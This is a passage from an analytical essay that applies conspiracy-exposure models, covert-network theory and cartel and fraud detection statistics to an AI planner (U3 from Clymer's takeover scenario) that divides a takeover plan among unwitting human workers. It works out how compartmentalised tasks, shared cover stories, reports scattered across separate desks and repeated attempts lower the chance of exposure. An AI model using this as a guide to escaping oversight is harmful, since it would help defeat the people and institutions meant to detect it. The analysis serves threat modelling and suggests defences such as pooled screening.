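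Hagen also rejects Grimes's assumption that any leak is enough to expose a secret. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, reported in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, but little happened as a result. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded in 1972. These cases refute the assumption as Grimes states it, but they affect his estimates less, because he counts the years until the secret finally came out. His p is therefore an exposure rate, which already accounts for leaks that were ignored.

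Hagen argues that the Tuskegee conspiracy lasted 40 years, since doctors deceived the men from 1932 onwards and not just after penicillin became available. This is surely right, and it lowers the Tuskegee estimate of p to about 2.6 in a million. With this value, a faked moon landing would take about four and a half years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure, so the change makes little difference there. Hagen also says that a secret as large and long as Tuskegee proves the whole analysis invalid, but that doesn't follow, because even with Grimes's original p, 6,700 people have about a one in three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years.

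### A yearly chance used as a rate

The formula also treats a probability as a rate. The part in square brackets is the chance of at least one exposure in a year, which can't be greater than 1. Grimes multiplies it by the number of years as if it were the average number of exposures per year, which has no upper limit. His rate therefore never goes above one exposure a year, however many people know the secret. If everyone on Earth were in on the moon landing hoax, the formula would still give it a 37 per cent chance of lasting its first year, and the chance of exposure would take three years to reach 95 per cent.

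This explains why the largest conspiracies in the 2016 paper all take between three and four years to reach that level. The suppressed cancer cure, with 714,000 conspirators, takes 3.17 years, while the climate hoax, with 405,000, takes 3.70 years.

The remedy is to use N times p as the rate, which turns Grimes's formula into the one for people and time given earlier. For the moon landing, 411,000 × 4.09 in a million is about 1.68 exposures a year. The chance of exposure reaches 95 per cent when the expected number of exposures reaches 3.0, since 1 − exp(−3.0) is about 0.95, and this takes about 1.8 years. (If p is estimated from PRISM in the same way, the result is 1.9.)

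In the 2021 paper, Grimes almost removes the problem, without mentioning it, by working in weeks. The limit becomes one exposure a week, which is too high to matter much. A group of drug developers with about 887,000 employees now reaches a 95 per cent chance of exposure in only 45 weeks, compared with more than three years for drug companies with 714,000 employees in the 2016 paper. The extra staff should shorten the time by about a fifth. Nearly all the rest of the reduction comes from changing the unit of time, which shouldn't affect the answer.

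The error understates the chance of exposure, so correcting it doesn't make any of the theories that Grimes wanted to refute more plausible. In a group of 100 or even 1,000 people, N times p is so far below 1 that the two methods give practically the same result.

### Loose lips and small groups

The idea that somebody would have talked is older than Grimes's model. In *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), the philosopher Keeley considered the theory that agents of the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, and Firearms knew about the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing in advance and covered it up. Keeley found it implausible that none of the bureau's local staff would have told the press, a lover or a relative. Government agencies are full of people with different aims, and no small group can control them all.

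He adds that such a theory has to implicate more people as time passes. If the FBI investigates and finds nothing, a believer must count the FBI among the conspirators, and then the reporters who failed to uncover the plot. Eventually the believer has to distrust so many people and institutions that hardly anything is left to believe.

Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, calls this reasoning the argument from loose lips and distinguishes three versions. Keeley's *epistemic* version holds that anyone who knows how many ways there are to expose a large conspiracy lacks, at first sight, good reason to believe in one that nobody has exposed. The *alethic* version, which concerns truth, holds that any large conspiracy would have come out by now, so theories about unexposed ones are false. In the *statistical* version, Grimes calculates how likely exposure is for a given number of people and years.

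Only the statistical version can be used to draw conclusions about recent conspiracies. The reasons behind the other two may support the idea that a large secret comes out eventually, but investigations are slow and conspirators have good reasons to keep quiet. A takeover plan might need only a few months, so exposure could come too late to stop it, even if historians were certain to work out what happened.

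None of the versions shows that a small group is likely to be exposed. Using Grimes's figures, Ross calculates that a conspiracy of 100 people would take about 7,327 years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure, and that the chance after a century is about 4 per cent. Against Keeley's claim that conspiracies must grow, Ross argues that conspirators can mislead an investigator instead of recruiting her. For example, an inspector who visits the rented office and finds a valid lease does not become a conspirator.

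The figure of 7,327 years is an upper limit, because Grimes made p as low as he reasonably could, so it doesn't show that small groups are safe. If only 300 people at the NSA could have exposed PRISM, a group of 100 would reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure in about 75 years. With p from the FBI scandal, it would take about 124 years. Ross's calculation does show that someone who relies on Grimes's model has no grounds for expecting a group of 100 to fail.

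In an appendix, Ross questions whether anyone can estimate p for secrets that are still unexposed. Their keepers may choose members more carefully or threaten them more harshly than the people behind PRISM did. An experiment would need dishonest subjects who feel little guilt and who would ruin their lives by talking, and no ethics board would allow it. Experiments on a divided plan are much less difficult because its unwitting participants are ordinary people doing ordinary work. Researchers can recruit such people and watch how they respond to an odd request.

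### Participants who do not know the secret

The biggest obstacle to applying these models to a divided plan is that Grimes counts only people with adequate knowledge of the deception towards N. If every participant is unwitting, no human has that knowledge, so N is zero and the formula gives a zero chance of exposure from within, however much time passes. This is wrong, because the driver can still mention the eleven boxes to someone who becomes curious about them.

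Grimes answers the suggestion that a conspiracy might keep most of its members unaware of it. He says that compartmentalization fails in medicine because scientists check each other's claims, so outsiders would discover false data and would have to join the cover-up. This is a fair reply for a false result that thousands of researchers rely on, but it doesn't apply to a task like a delivery, which nobody tries to replicate.

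An unwitting participant has less to reveal than a conspirator but also less reason to stay loyal, so it isn't obvious which has the higher exposure rate. Ross lists what a conspirator could lose by talking, including money, reputation and liberty, but most of these losses don't apply to an unwitting driver.

One way to think about this is to split the exposure rate into two parts:

exposure rate = leaks per person per year × chance that a leak becomes exposure

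Suppose, with invented numbers, that a knowing accomplice has a 1 per cent chance of leaking each year and that half of such leaks lead to exposure, so his exposure rate is 0.5 per cent a year. The driver mentions his strange client 20 times a year. If one remark in 10,000 reaches somebody who recognises the plan, the driver's rate is 0.2 per cent, less than half the accomplice's. If one in 1,000 does, it is 2 per cent, four times the accomplice's. The chance that a remark exposes the plan depends on how much a fragment reveals, and so partly on how finely the planner divides the work.

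Over time, the risk of exposure from conspirators may also fall, while the risk from unwitting participants may rise. Ross argues that a conspirator who has kept a secret for ten years is likely to keep it for an eleventh. An unwitting participant may instead grow more suspicious, like the driver who starts to wonder by his sixth delivery.

This uncertainty greatly changes the estimated risk. If U3's laboratories employ 200 people for four months, or about 67 person-years, the chance that one of them exposes the plan is less than 0.03 per cent at Grimes's lowest rate, 1.6 per cent at his highest, and 74 per cent at a rate of 2 per cent per person per year. Yearly detection rates for cartels and frauds are a more realistic guide than three famous scandals, though people in cartels and frauds, like those in the scandals, usually know what they are hiding.

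### When everyone believes the same cover story

All the formulas so far assume that participants act independently. Ross doubts this even for conspirators, because those in charge can threaten the others into silence, giving many people the same reason to keep quiet. In a divided plan, the *common cause* (a shared factor that leads people to notice or miss the same thing) is more likely to be a cover story. The staff of U3's laboratories all believe they are working on Alzheimer's disease. A convincing story fools nearly all of them, but many may notice an obvious flaw.

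Suppose 100 people hear the same story, which is equally likely to be perfect or flawed. If it is perfect, p is 0 for all of them, and if it is flawed, p is 2 per cent for all of them. The average p is still 1 per cent, for which the basic formula gives a 63 per cent chance of exposure. But the chance is zero with a perfect story and about 87 per cent with a flawed one, so the overall chance is about 43 per cent. Both calculations assume one exposure per plan on average, but when the story is shared, all the exposures occur in the half of plans whose story is flawed.

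Differences between individuals do not have this effect. If 50 of the 100 people are incurious, with a p of 0, and the other 50 have a p of 2 per cent, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent, which is only slightly higher than before. The planner benefits when the same thing decides whether everyone is curious, but not when some people are incurious and the rest are correspondingly more curious.

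This holds for any uncertainty that the whole group shares. The chance of exposure becomes

P = 1 − average of (1 − p)ⁿ

where the average covers the possible values of p. Because (1 − p)ⁿ falls steeply at first and then levels off as p increases, its average is never lower than its value at the average p. The basic formula therefore gives the highest chance of exposure possible for a given average, and any shared uncertainty brings it down.

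Adding people also raises the risk of exposure less when they share a story. If participants are independent and p is 1 per cent, 1,000 people make exposure almost certain. If they all share the story that is equally likely to be perfect or flawed, the chance of exposure cannot exceed 50 per cent, even with a million people. A critic who argues that a plan must fail because it involves so many people assumes that at least some of them can see through it.

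A first year without exposure is also stronger evidence that a plan will stay hidden when the participants share a story. Suppose the 2 per cent applies to each year and none of the 100 people exposes the plan in the first. The story is then probably a good one, and the chance of exposure in the second year is only about 10 per cent, down from 43 per cent in the first. With independent participants at a constant 1 per cent, the chance would be 63 per cent in both years. This is a reason not to be reassured when a plan's participants have been in place for a long time without complaining.

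The number of separate stories can matter more than the number of people. If the planner divides the 100 people into ten groups and gives each group its own story, each again equally likely to be perfect or flawed, the chance of exposure rises from 43 to about 62 per cent, close to the result for independent participants. A planner that hires a driver, a technician and a biologist for unrelated jobs might need a different story for each. A single story would avoid this, but anyone who saw through it would then have a reason to ask what everyone else was doing.

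## When further division stops helping the planner

A planner that hires more people can show each of them less of the plan, but each added person could mention the job to someone else.

Whether further division helps depends on how fast suspicion falls as the number of people rises. If the planner doubles the number of people and each becomes less than half as likely to expose the plan, the total risk goes down. If each becomes only a third less likely to do so, the total risk goes up. (This is a rule of thumb, because two people can expose the same plan, but it works well while the chances are small.)

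Some divisions probably reduce suspicion much more than others. Separating the person who pays the bills from the person who sees the machines hides a lot, while splitting the bills between two bookkeepers hides much less. A task can also be too small to seem normal. Few technicians would wonder about a job setting up a room of computers, but one who had to drive across town to plug in a single cable might well mention it to someone.

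### An invented example

Suppose that in a plan with n people, each person's chance of exposing it is

0.5/n^1.5 + 0.005

The first term is the suspicion that comes from the fragment itself. It falls faster than the number of people rises, so with four times as many people each is only an eighth as suspicious. The second term, a fixed 0.5 per cent, covers errors and odd payments, which can happen however small the job is. The planner might pay an invoice twice, for example, or a bank might query a transfer. If the participants act independently, the basic formula gives these results:

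| People | Chance that a given person exposes the plan | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 22.5% |
| 14 | 1.5% | 18.5% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 19.2% |
| 100 | 0.55% | 42.4% |

Going from one person to five removes more than half of the risk. The risk is lowest with about 14 people, but anything from 10 to 20 is nearly as good. With 100 people, most of that benefit is lost, because almost all of each person's risk comes from the fixed 0.5 per cent, which the planner can't reduce by making the jobs smaller. Without that fixed part, 100 people would expose the plan only about 5 per cent of the time.

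The result also depends on the power in the first term. If it is 0.5 instead of 1.5, suspicion falls more slowly than the number of people rises, so dividing the plan raises the chance of exposure from the start. That chance is 73 per cent with five people and 92 per cent with 20.

These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured either term for a real plan, but they show a pattern. The first few divisions can help the planner a great deal, and the next few make little difference. Later ones hurt the planner if part of each person's risk stays the same however little he sees.

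This also suggests a way to make such plans harder to carry out. If banks and hiring websites checked their clients more carefully and raised the fixed part from 0.5 to 2 per cent, the planner's best choice would be five or six people, with a 28 per cent chance of exposure, compared with 40 per cent for a 20-person plan. The checks would push the planner towards larger fragments, which reveal more.

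### The assembler's share of the risk

The table leaves out the assembler. If the 20-person plan also needs an assembler who has a 30 per cent chance of understanding what he is making, and who exposes the plan if he does, the total risk of exposure rises from 19 to about 43 per cent. Dividing the other work more finely can't remove that 30 per cent, because he still assembles the same object.

It also makes the other divisions less useful. With this assembler, going from five people to 14 lowers the total risk from 46 to 43 per cent, which may not justify finding nine more people.

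The calculation overstates the planner's risk in one respect, because an assembler who understands the plan may keep quiet or understand it too late. If he reports it in time in half of the cases where he understands it, the minimum risk is 15 per cent instead of 30.

A planner might also try to divide the assembly step. Other people could build sealed units, so that the last person only had to join two closed boxes. The last person would probably understand less, but whoever built each box would see what went into it, and somebody would have to open the boxes if they didn't work together. The 30 per cent is therefore a minimum for a particular final task. A planner can lower it by changing the task, but this requires more people and adds more things that can go wrong.

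### Handovers and faulty parts

A planner who divides a job among 20 people has to specify where each fragment ends and the next begins, in instructions that make sense to someone who doesn't know the purpose. Nobody has to write this down when one person does the whole job. Twenty fragments done one after another have 19 handovers, and if every fragment had to fit every other, there would be 190 pairs to get right.

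Dividing a plan into more fragments also makes it more likely that at least one will be faulty. If each fragment has a 95 per cent chance of coming out right the first time, the chance that all of them do is 77 per cent for a plan with five fragments and 36 per cent for a plan with 20. With 100 fragments, the chance is less than 1 per cent, and the planner should expect about five faults.

Fixing a fault usually means telling someone more. Suppose the planner asks an electrician to add sockets to the rented office, and the power cuts out when the technician switches on the machines. The electrician can fix this if he knows how much electricity the machines use, but then he also knows that his client isn't furnishing an ordinary office. The planner could hire a different electrician who knows nothing about the first visit, but that adds another participant and leaves the first one wondering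 why nobody called him back.

Standard parts reduce this problem because the planner has little to specify when it orders them. It can therefore divide the work of equipping a computer room with computers, racks and plugs much more finely than the work of inventing something.

Coordination is difficult even for secret groups whose members share a goal. *Assessing the Dangers of Illicit Networks* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones, 2008) argues that the many scholars who described such networks as fluid and adaptable were too quick to compare them with business networks and overlooked problems of distance, coordination and security. Its main example is al-Qaida, whose members, unlike unwitting participants, knew what they were working towards.

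An AI planner would have some advantages over a human ringleader. It could write detailed instructions for hundreds of people at once and answer their questions at any hour. This would make coordination easier, but it wouldn't change what the electrician learns when he asks about the machines.

### Reports that reach different desks

Dividing the plan may also divide any reports that participants make. *Pooling of reports* means bringing separate suspicions together in one place, where someone can see them as a single pattern.

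If a plan has 50 participants, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting something odd, the chance of at least one report is 92 per cent. But a single report of a strange client looks much like a complaint about a badly run company, so investigators might act only when they have three. If all the reports go to one desk, the chance that it receives at least three is 46 per cent. If the reports instead go to five bodies that share nothing, such as a bank, a hiring website and three police forces, each covering ten participants, the chance that any of them receives at least three is about 6 per cent, even though each participant is just as likely to report.

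Acting on every report would avoid the problem but create a lot of useless work. Suppose the same desk also receives reports about 10,000 innocent projects, each with 50 people who each have a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting something. If the desk acts on a single report, it will investigate about 2,200 innocent projects. If it waits for three, it will investigate about 20. Waiting is sensible for a desk that receives every report, but five separate desks following the same rule would miss almost everything.

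A shared desk would also have to recognise that the reports it receives concern the same plan. The landlord might complain about a company, the electrician about an address and the bank about an account. If no document connects the three, an official who read them all could still treat them as separate minor problems. The 46 per cent would also be lower if the participants shared a convincing cover story.

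Synthetic DNA, which companies make to order, raises this problem in a more dangerous field. As Stewart explains in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, when a customer splits an order among several suppliers, no single supplier can judge the whole. If the suppliers took part in shared screening, one body could look at the parts together, and splitting an order would hide much less.

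### Secret organisations with knowing members

Economists have studied a similar conflict in organisations whose members take part knowingly. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) examines how much criminals should know about each other. In its model, each member has information about himself, such as his identity or evidence against him, that he can reveal to another member. Members repeatedly choose whether to do work that benefits the organisation but leaves them individually worse off. Anyone who holds a member's information can punish him for shirking, which makes him more reliable. But when the police catch a member, they also catch everyone whose information he holds.

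The best structure depends on how likely the police are to catch each member. If the chances are similar, the members should share nothing or form pairs in which each knows only the other. If the chances differ greatly, the members most at risk should give their information to one or two people whom the police are unlikely to catch.

In a four-member example from Baccara and Bar-Isaac's 2006 draft, the organisation gains 1 when one member reveals themselves to another and loses 2 for each member caught. Two of the members, here called Ann and Bob, each have a one in four chance of being caught directly. If Ann reveals herself to Bob, the organisation loses more only when the police catch Bob and would not have caught Ann anyway, which has a probability of 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. The expected loss is 2 × 3/16 = 3/8, less than the gain of 1, so the link is worth having. The other two members, who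 have a higher chance of being caught, should form their own pair if that chance is no more than 7/16. Above that, it is better for both of them to reveal themselves to Ann or Bob.

The draft also considers police who find criminals through their crimes, so that members who do more criminal work are easier to catch. The best structure can then be a hierarchy in which the person at the top holds everyone's information but does no criminal work, and so never attracts the attention of the police.

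An AI planner looks rather like a gang leader. It knows about all the participants, who needn't know about each other, and it does none of the physical work. But the AI's developer may be able to read its messages, whereas the police could not read a careful gang leader's. A developer who finds the right messages learns about every participant at once, so dividing the work more finely doesn't protect the planner from this kind of discovery.

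Unlike the members in the model, unwitting participants work for pay and don't need the threat of punishment. This removes the model's main benefit from sharing information, so the only remaining reason to share it is to make the parts fit. If the work allows it, a planner can therefore keep its participants more isolated from each other than a gang leader could.

They also have less to tell the police. *Interrogation Methods and Terror Networks* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) examines how the structure of a terrorist network changes with the legal limits on interrogation. Such limits would matter little for the driver, who would willingly answer every question but could name only his client. The 2006 draft leaves out members who volunteer what they know, as a driver with no crime to hide might.

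Punishing people who fail to report a plot may also work differently when the participants are unwitting. In the model in Zhou's *Optimal Size of Rebellions*, a leader may recruit a smaller group if the authorities punish both the rebels and people who knew about the rebellion but did not report it. The penalty for not reporting would not frighten a driver who knows nothing, and it might even discourage someone with a vague suspicion from finding out more, since he would then have something to report.

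### Who talks to whom

A network's shape also affects how much its members can communicate without exposing each other. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, look for the shape that best balances secrecy against coordination. According to *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019), their method multiplies a network's communication score by its secrecy score and selects the network with the highest product.

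The communication score is 1 divided by the average number of steps between two members, so it equals 1 when all members talk directly to each other. The secrecy score is the average share of the network that stays hidden after the authorities identify one member. In the simplest version, the authorities are equally likely to identify any member, and they then trace each of that member's contacts with probability p.

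In a group of ten people where p is 80 per cent and everyone talks to everyone, identifying one member also reveals about seven of the other nine. The communication score is 1 and the secrecy score is 0.18, so their product is 0.18. In a star, where nine people talk only to a tenth in the middle, messages take longer but most discoveries reveal at most one other person. The communication score falls to 0.56 and the secrecy score rises to 0.76, so the star is better, with a product of 0.42. When p is 20 per cent, the product is 0.72 for the group that talks freely and 0.48 for the star. The two products are equal when p is 50 per cent.

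A divided plan naturally forms a star, because the participants deal only with the planner. They hardly need to communicate with each other, so the planner loses less by keeping them apart than the model assumes. But the planner has the most contacts, and the simplest version of the model treats it as no easier to find than anyone else. Lindelauf and colleagues conclude that a reinforced ring or a wheel is best if members with more contacts are easier to find. An AI that writes to a hundred strangers may be more conspicuous than any of the people it hires.

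The best shape for a network depends on the model's assumptions. In *A game of hide and seek in networks* (2020), it is either a ring or a closely connected core whose members each have one outside contact, and some people stay unconnected. Evidence from real groups doesn't identify a single best shape either. The sociologist Nick Crossley points out that empirical studies find the structure of covert networks varies with their strategies for staying secret and the conditions they work in.

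Some real groups also become less careful as they get closer to acting. According to *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization*, the cells behind attacks in South-East Asia and Madrid became denser and more cohesive as they prepared. One explanation is that terrorists who feel safe concentrate on the attack rather than on rearranging their contacts. Unwitting participants who have never met can't form closer ties like this. But their work still has to be combined, so in a divided plan the extra communication would probably pass between the planner and the assembler.

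### Needing every part and needing one success

Some secret schemes become more likely to work as more people are involved, at least up to a point. In *phishing*, an attacker sends many people messages meant to trick them into giving an intruder access to a computer system, and only one of them has to fall for it. A divided plan, by contrast, can't work without every essential fragment.

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, model a phishing attack on one organisation. Their baseline, which excludes AI, gives each message a 3 per cent chance of fooling its recipient, a 1.5 per cent chance that a person reports it and a 1 per cent chance that a machine detects it. The chance that an attacker gets in undetected with N messages is

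[1 − 0.97ᴺ] × [0.985 × 0.99]ᴺ

The chance of undetected entry is the chance that at least one message works, which rises with N, multiplied by the chance that no person or system raises the alarm, which falls with N. The product peaks at 26 messages, when the attacker has a 55 per cent chance of fooling someone and a 52 per cent chance of avoiding an alarm, giving a 28 per cent chance of undetected entry. With 100 messages, that chance is only about 8 per cent.

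Lohn and Jackson chose these parameters in 2022 as a rough baseline for messages written by humans, and stress that the rates vary between organisations and campaigns. If they assume an AI can write messages as convincing as those that skilled attackers aim at particular people, the chance peaks at 84 per cent, with nine messages. Adding a machine that detects a quarter of such messages brings the peak back down to 28 per cent, with two messages. They also assume that the messages are independent and that one report is enough to find all the other messages. As with reports about a divided plan, the second assumption fails if nobody connects the messages.

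For comparison, imagine a divided plan with 26 essential fragments and the same chance of an alarm from each participant. Each fragment has a 97 per cent chance of coming out right, compared with 3 per cent for each phishing message. But all 26 come out right only 45 per cent of the time, and the chance that they do so without an alarm is 24 per cent, slightly lower than the phishing attacker's chance of succeeding without one.

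The difference grows with the number of people. With 50 messages, the attacker still has about a 22 per cent chance of undetected entry, while a plan with 50 essential fragments has about a 6 per cent chance of succeeding without an alarm.

Duplicating the fragments helps the planner only slightly. If it gives each of the 26 fragments to two people, a fragment fails only when both versions are faulty, and all 26 come out right 98 per cent of the time. But 52 people can now raise the alarm, so the chance of succeeding without an alarm rises only from 24 to 26 per cent.

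The planner could also start again after a failure, as Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to do when one route is closed. In the 26-fragment plan, 28 per cent of attempts fail without raising an alarm, and the planner can try again after each of these. If the first alarm stops it for good, unlimited attempts raise its chance of success from 24 to about 33 per cent. If alarms don't stop it, because the reports go to different people or nobody believes them, it can keep trying until every part works.

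## How often real secret schemes are discovered

Most of the exposure rates in these models are invented. To measure one, researchers need a kind of secret scheme that many groups attempt and whose failures are recorded. The best-studied example is the *cartel*, a group of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high or divide customers among themselves. Competition authorities publish cartel convictions, usually with dates, so economists can work out how long each cartel lasted.

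### Yearly rates for cartels

Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated that the US federal authorities had at most a 13 to 17 per cent chance of indicting a price-fixing conspiracy in any one year. They based this on how long the conspiracies had lasted, using data from 184 convictions between 1961 and 1988. If a cartel has the same chance of ending every year, its average life in years is 1 divided by that chance, so an average of between six and seven years implies a chance of about 15 per cent.

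*Cartels* (Combe, Monnier and Legal, 2008) used the same kind of model to estimate a yearly chance of discovery of 12.9 to 13.3 per cent for cartels that the European Commission had convicted since 1969. A study of more than 200 cartels in developing countries produced a higher estimate of 24 per cent, cited in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?* (Harrington and Wei, 2017).

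A constant yearly chance r adds up to 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ over t years:

| Yearly chance | Four months | Three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5% | 34% | 75% |
| 17% | 6% | 43% | 84% |
| 24% | 9% | 56% | 94% |

In Clymer's story, U3's laboratories need four months. At these rates, the exposure objection is strong against a ten-year plan but weak against one that short.

### Discovery and collapse

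Even these rates are probably too high, because they also include the chance that a cartel collapses by itself, for example when market conditions change and the firms no longer gain by sticking to the agreement. Harrington and Wei show that cartels' lifespans don't reveal how many were caught and how many collapsed.

Let c be the chance that a cartel collapses in a given year, and d the chance that the authorities discover it if it hasn't collapsed. The chance that it gets through the year is (1 − c)(1 − d). Economists can work out this product from the durations, but many combinations of c and d give the same product:

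| Yearly chance of discovery (d) | Yearly chance of collapse (c) | Average life | Share of cartels ever discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 6.7 years | 100% |
| 5% | 10.5% | 6.7 years | 30% |
| 1% | 14.1% | 6.7 years | 6% |

The last column assumes that the authorities never discover a cartel after it has collapsed. All three rows produce the same durations, so the data fit equally well whether the authorities eventually catch every cartel or 6 per cent of them.

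About 15 per cent is therefore an upper limit on the chance of discovery. Economists have often treated it as the chance itself, for instance when calculating the best level of fines or setting the risk of a penalty in a laboratory experiment. Harrington and Wei give several examples and admit that one of them had made the same mistake.

If a planner abandons a divided plan, or part of it fails without anyone raising an alarm, that does not show that people are good at noticing such plans.

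### The schemes missing from the sample

Researchers can study only the illegal cartels that somebody discovered, and these may differ from the rest. Economists have disagreed about which way this *selection problem* distorts the results. Bryant and Eckard suggested that undetected cartels typically last at least as long as detected ones, so their own estimate would be too high for cartels in general. Levenstein and Suslow thought that very short-lived cartels might form and dissolve before the authorities noticed, so the average cartel would have a shorter life than the records suggest.

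Harrington and Wei found that neither distortion occurs if all cartels have the same chances of ending and of being discovered. Suppose that 1,000 cartels start together, a fifth of the remaining ones end each year, and the authorities discover half of those that end. In the first three years, 200, 160 and 128 cartels end, and the authorities discover 100, 80 and 64 of them. Because the authorities discover the same share at every age, the discovered cartels last as long on average as the others.

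Some people hide their schemes better than others, so a study of discovered schemes alone can overestimate the chance of discovery. Imagine 100 careless schemes, each with a 30 per cent yearly chance of discovery, and 100 careful ones, each with a 2 per cent chance. All of them end after five years if nobody has found them. Investigators would find about 83 of the careless schemes and 10 of the careful ones. A researcher who studied only those 93 would put the average yearly chance of discovery at about 27 per cent, but the average for all 200 would be 16 per cent.

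Harrington and Wei allowed for such differences, applied their model to data on discovered cartels, and found that the bias was modest. They concluded that an average cartel has a 17 per cent chance each year of collapsing or getting caught. Their result suggests that discovered cartels are a fair guide to how long cartels last, but it doesn't show how many cartels the authorities catch.

The calculation also assumes the recorded dates are correct. A cartel's official starting date is either the earliest date for which there is evidence or the result of a negotiation between the firms and the authority. Cartels probably last longer than the records show, which would make the true yearly chance of discovery even lower.

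Researchers can partly avoid the selection problem by studying legal cartels. Finland, Norway and several other European countries used to allow cartels as long as they registered with the government, so researchers have lists that don't depend on anyone catching them. They can use these lists to estimate how long such agreements last, but not how often somebody reveals a secret one, because registered cartels weren't secret.

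Davies and Ormosi use simulations to estimate how much harm undetected cartels do. By their cautious estimate, it is at least twice as much as detected cartels do. If so, detected cartels account for at most a third of all the harm from cartels.

### Catching the same firm twice

A biologist can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later making a second catch. If she marks 100 fish and a tenth of the second catch have marks, the lake probably holds about 1,000. Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, applied a related method to firms, treating discovery by the European Commission as the mark. The sample consisted of 492 firms from 110 cases between 1984 and 2005, and the Commission caught 94 of these firms more than once.

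Suppose that the Commission catches a firm in one year, doesn't catch it in the next, catches it again in the third and doesn't catch it in the fourth. The firm must still have been catchable in the second year, so the Commission missed it then. Let p be the chance of catching such a firm in a given year, and s the chance that it stays catchable from one year to the next. The probability of this record is

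s(1 − p) × sp × (1 − sp)

Ormosi fitted p and s to the records of all 492 firms, letting p vary from year to year. Because s allows for firms that drop out, this method partly separates discovery from the other ways collusion ends, which Bryant and Eckard's method can't do.

In all but three of the years from 1985 to 2005, the estimated chance of catching a colluding firm was below 20 per cent, and often below 10. A firm that had just been caught had only a 29 per cent chance of still being catchable the following year. For firms that were still catchable after that year, the chance of remaining so rose to 88 per cent a year. Firms that stopped being catchable may have gone out of business, stopped colluding or learned to hide it better, and the method doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

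The selection problem remains, because a firm enters the sample only when the Commission catches it for the first time. Ormosi therefore treats the results as an upper limit for all colluding firms. A large firm with many divisions has more chances of getting caught than any one of its divisions, which also raises the estimate.

According to the abstract of an earlier version of Ormosi's *A Tip of the Iceberg?* (2014), the authorities discover less than a fifth of all cartels, but the estimates are for single years. At 15 per cent a year, a firm that could be detected for six years would have a 62 per cent chance of getting caught. The published version uses the same method, and its data cover 588 firms that the European Commission caught between 1985 and 2009. Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, notes in an assessment of cartel detection in Spain that few other estimates exist.

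The 2011 estimates peak around 1993 and 1998. Ormosi suggests the peaks may be linked to leniency programmes, which reduce the penalty for a firm that confesses. The United States reformed its programme in 1993, and the European Union introduced one in 1996. These programmes work because cartel members know they are guilty and that another member could confess first. Leniency would do little to expose a divided plan, because a driver who has only delivered some boxes has nothing to confess.

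### How frauds come to light

Cartel studies estimate how often schemes end but provide less information about who exposes them. A better source for that is the survey that the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, carries out every two years. It covers *occupational fraud*, in which people use their jobs to steal from or cheat the organisation they work for. The latest edition, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), describes 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. ACFE asked each investigator about the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and included only completed investigations in which the investigator was reasonably sure who was responsible.

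Tips led to the discovery of 43 per cent of the frauds. Internal audits came next with 15 per cent, while confessions accounted for about 1 per cent. Employees gave 55 per cent of the tips, customers 21 per cent and suppliers 11 per cent. Some of the employees may have been accomplices, but the tips from customers and suppliers show that people outside a scheme often expose it. Grimes's model leaves such people out, so it would not account for a large share of discoveries.

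Frauds also seem to be found sooner when people have somewhere to report them. The median fraud lasted 11 months in organisations with a hotline or similar channel and 17 months in those without one. The hotlines may not explain the difference, since organisations that have them probably take other precautions too. Frauds found through surveillance and monitoring had lasted a median of six months, compared with 12 for those found through tips and 24 for those the police reported to the organisation.

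The investigators reported that 84 per cent of fraudsters had shown at least one warning sign, such as living beyond their means (39 per cent). But they recorded these signs after they knew who was guilty. A colleague who sees an expensive new car can think of many innocent explanations for it, and the survey didn't measure how many honest employees showed the same signs.

Organisations often kept their discoveries to themselves, referring only 54 per cent of cases to law enforcement. Of the organisations that made no referral, 51 per cent thought internal discipline was enough and 35 per cent feared bad publicity. If a divided plan involved a few odd payments through a company's accounts, the company might likewise dismiss somebody and tell no one, so nobody could combine its suspicions with other reports.

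### Duration and the number of people

The median fraud lasted 12 months before discovery, but the survey included only frauds that were eventually discovered. If there were one undiscovered fraud for each of these, the chance of discovery in the first year would be about 25 per cent rather than 50. Nobody knows how many frauds go undiscovered, so the survey can't provide a yearly rate.

Its results on group size fit poorly with the exposure objection. Frauds lasted a median of 12 months whether they involved one person, two people, or three or more. If each person had the same independent chance of exposing the fraud, frauds by three people should have lasted a median of four months.

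One possible reason for this is that people who work together can get around checks that would stop one person, as when an employee approves a false invoice that a colleague submitted. ACFE suggests that this helps explain why frauds by three or more people cost a median of $324,000, compared with $55,000 for frauds by one. Another possible reason is that the survey may leave out many groups caught quickly, because investigators reported their largest cases and frauds that last longer tend to cost more. The survey also leaves out groups that nobody caught.

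These durations therefore show only that a larger group's scheme doesn't always end sooner, even when its members know they are committing a crime, and not that adding people is safe. The members' positions may matter more than how many of them there are. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of eight months, while those by owners and executives lasted 23 months, perhaps because fewer people can question what an executive does.

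### From schemes to people

The models of exposure need a rate for each person, but the cartel studies give one for the whole scheme. If 20 people know about a typical cartel (an invented number), a 13 per cent yearly chance of discovery for the cartel is equivalent to about 0.7 per cent for each person, nearly 30 times the highest of Grimes's estimates. At that rate, U3's 200 laboratory workers would have a 37 per cent chance of exposing the plan in four months. If the whole group of laboratories instead had the same chance of discovery as one cartel, the chance of exposure in four months would be 4.5 per cent.

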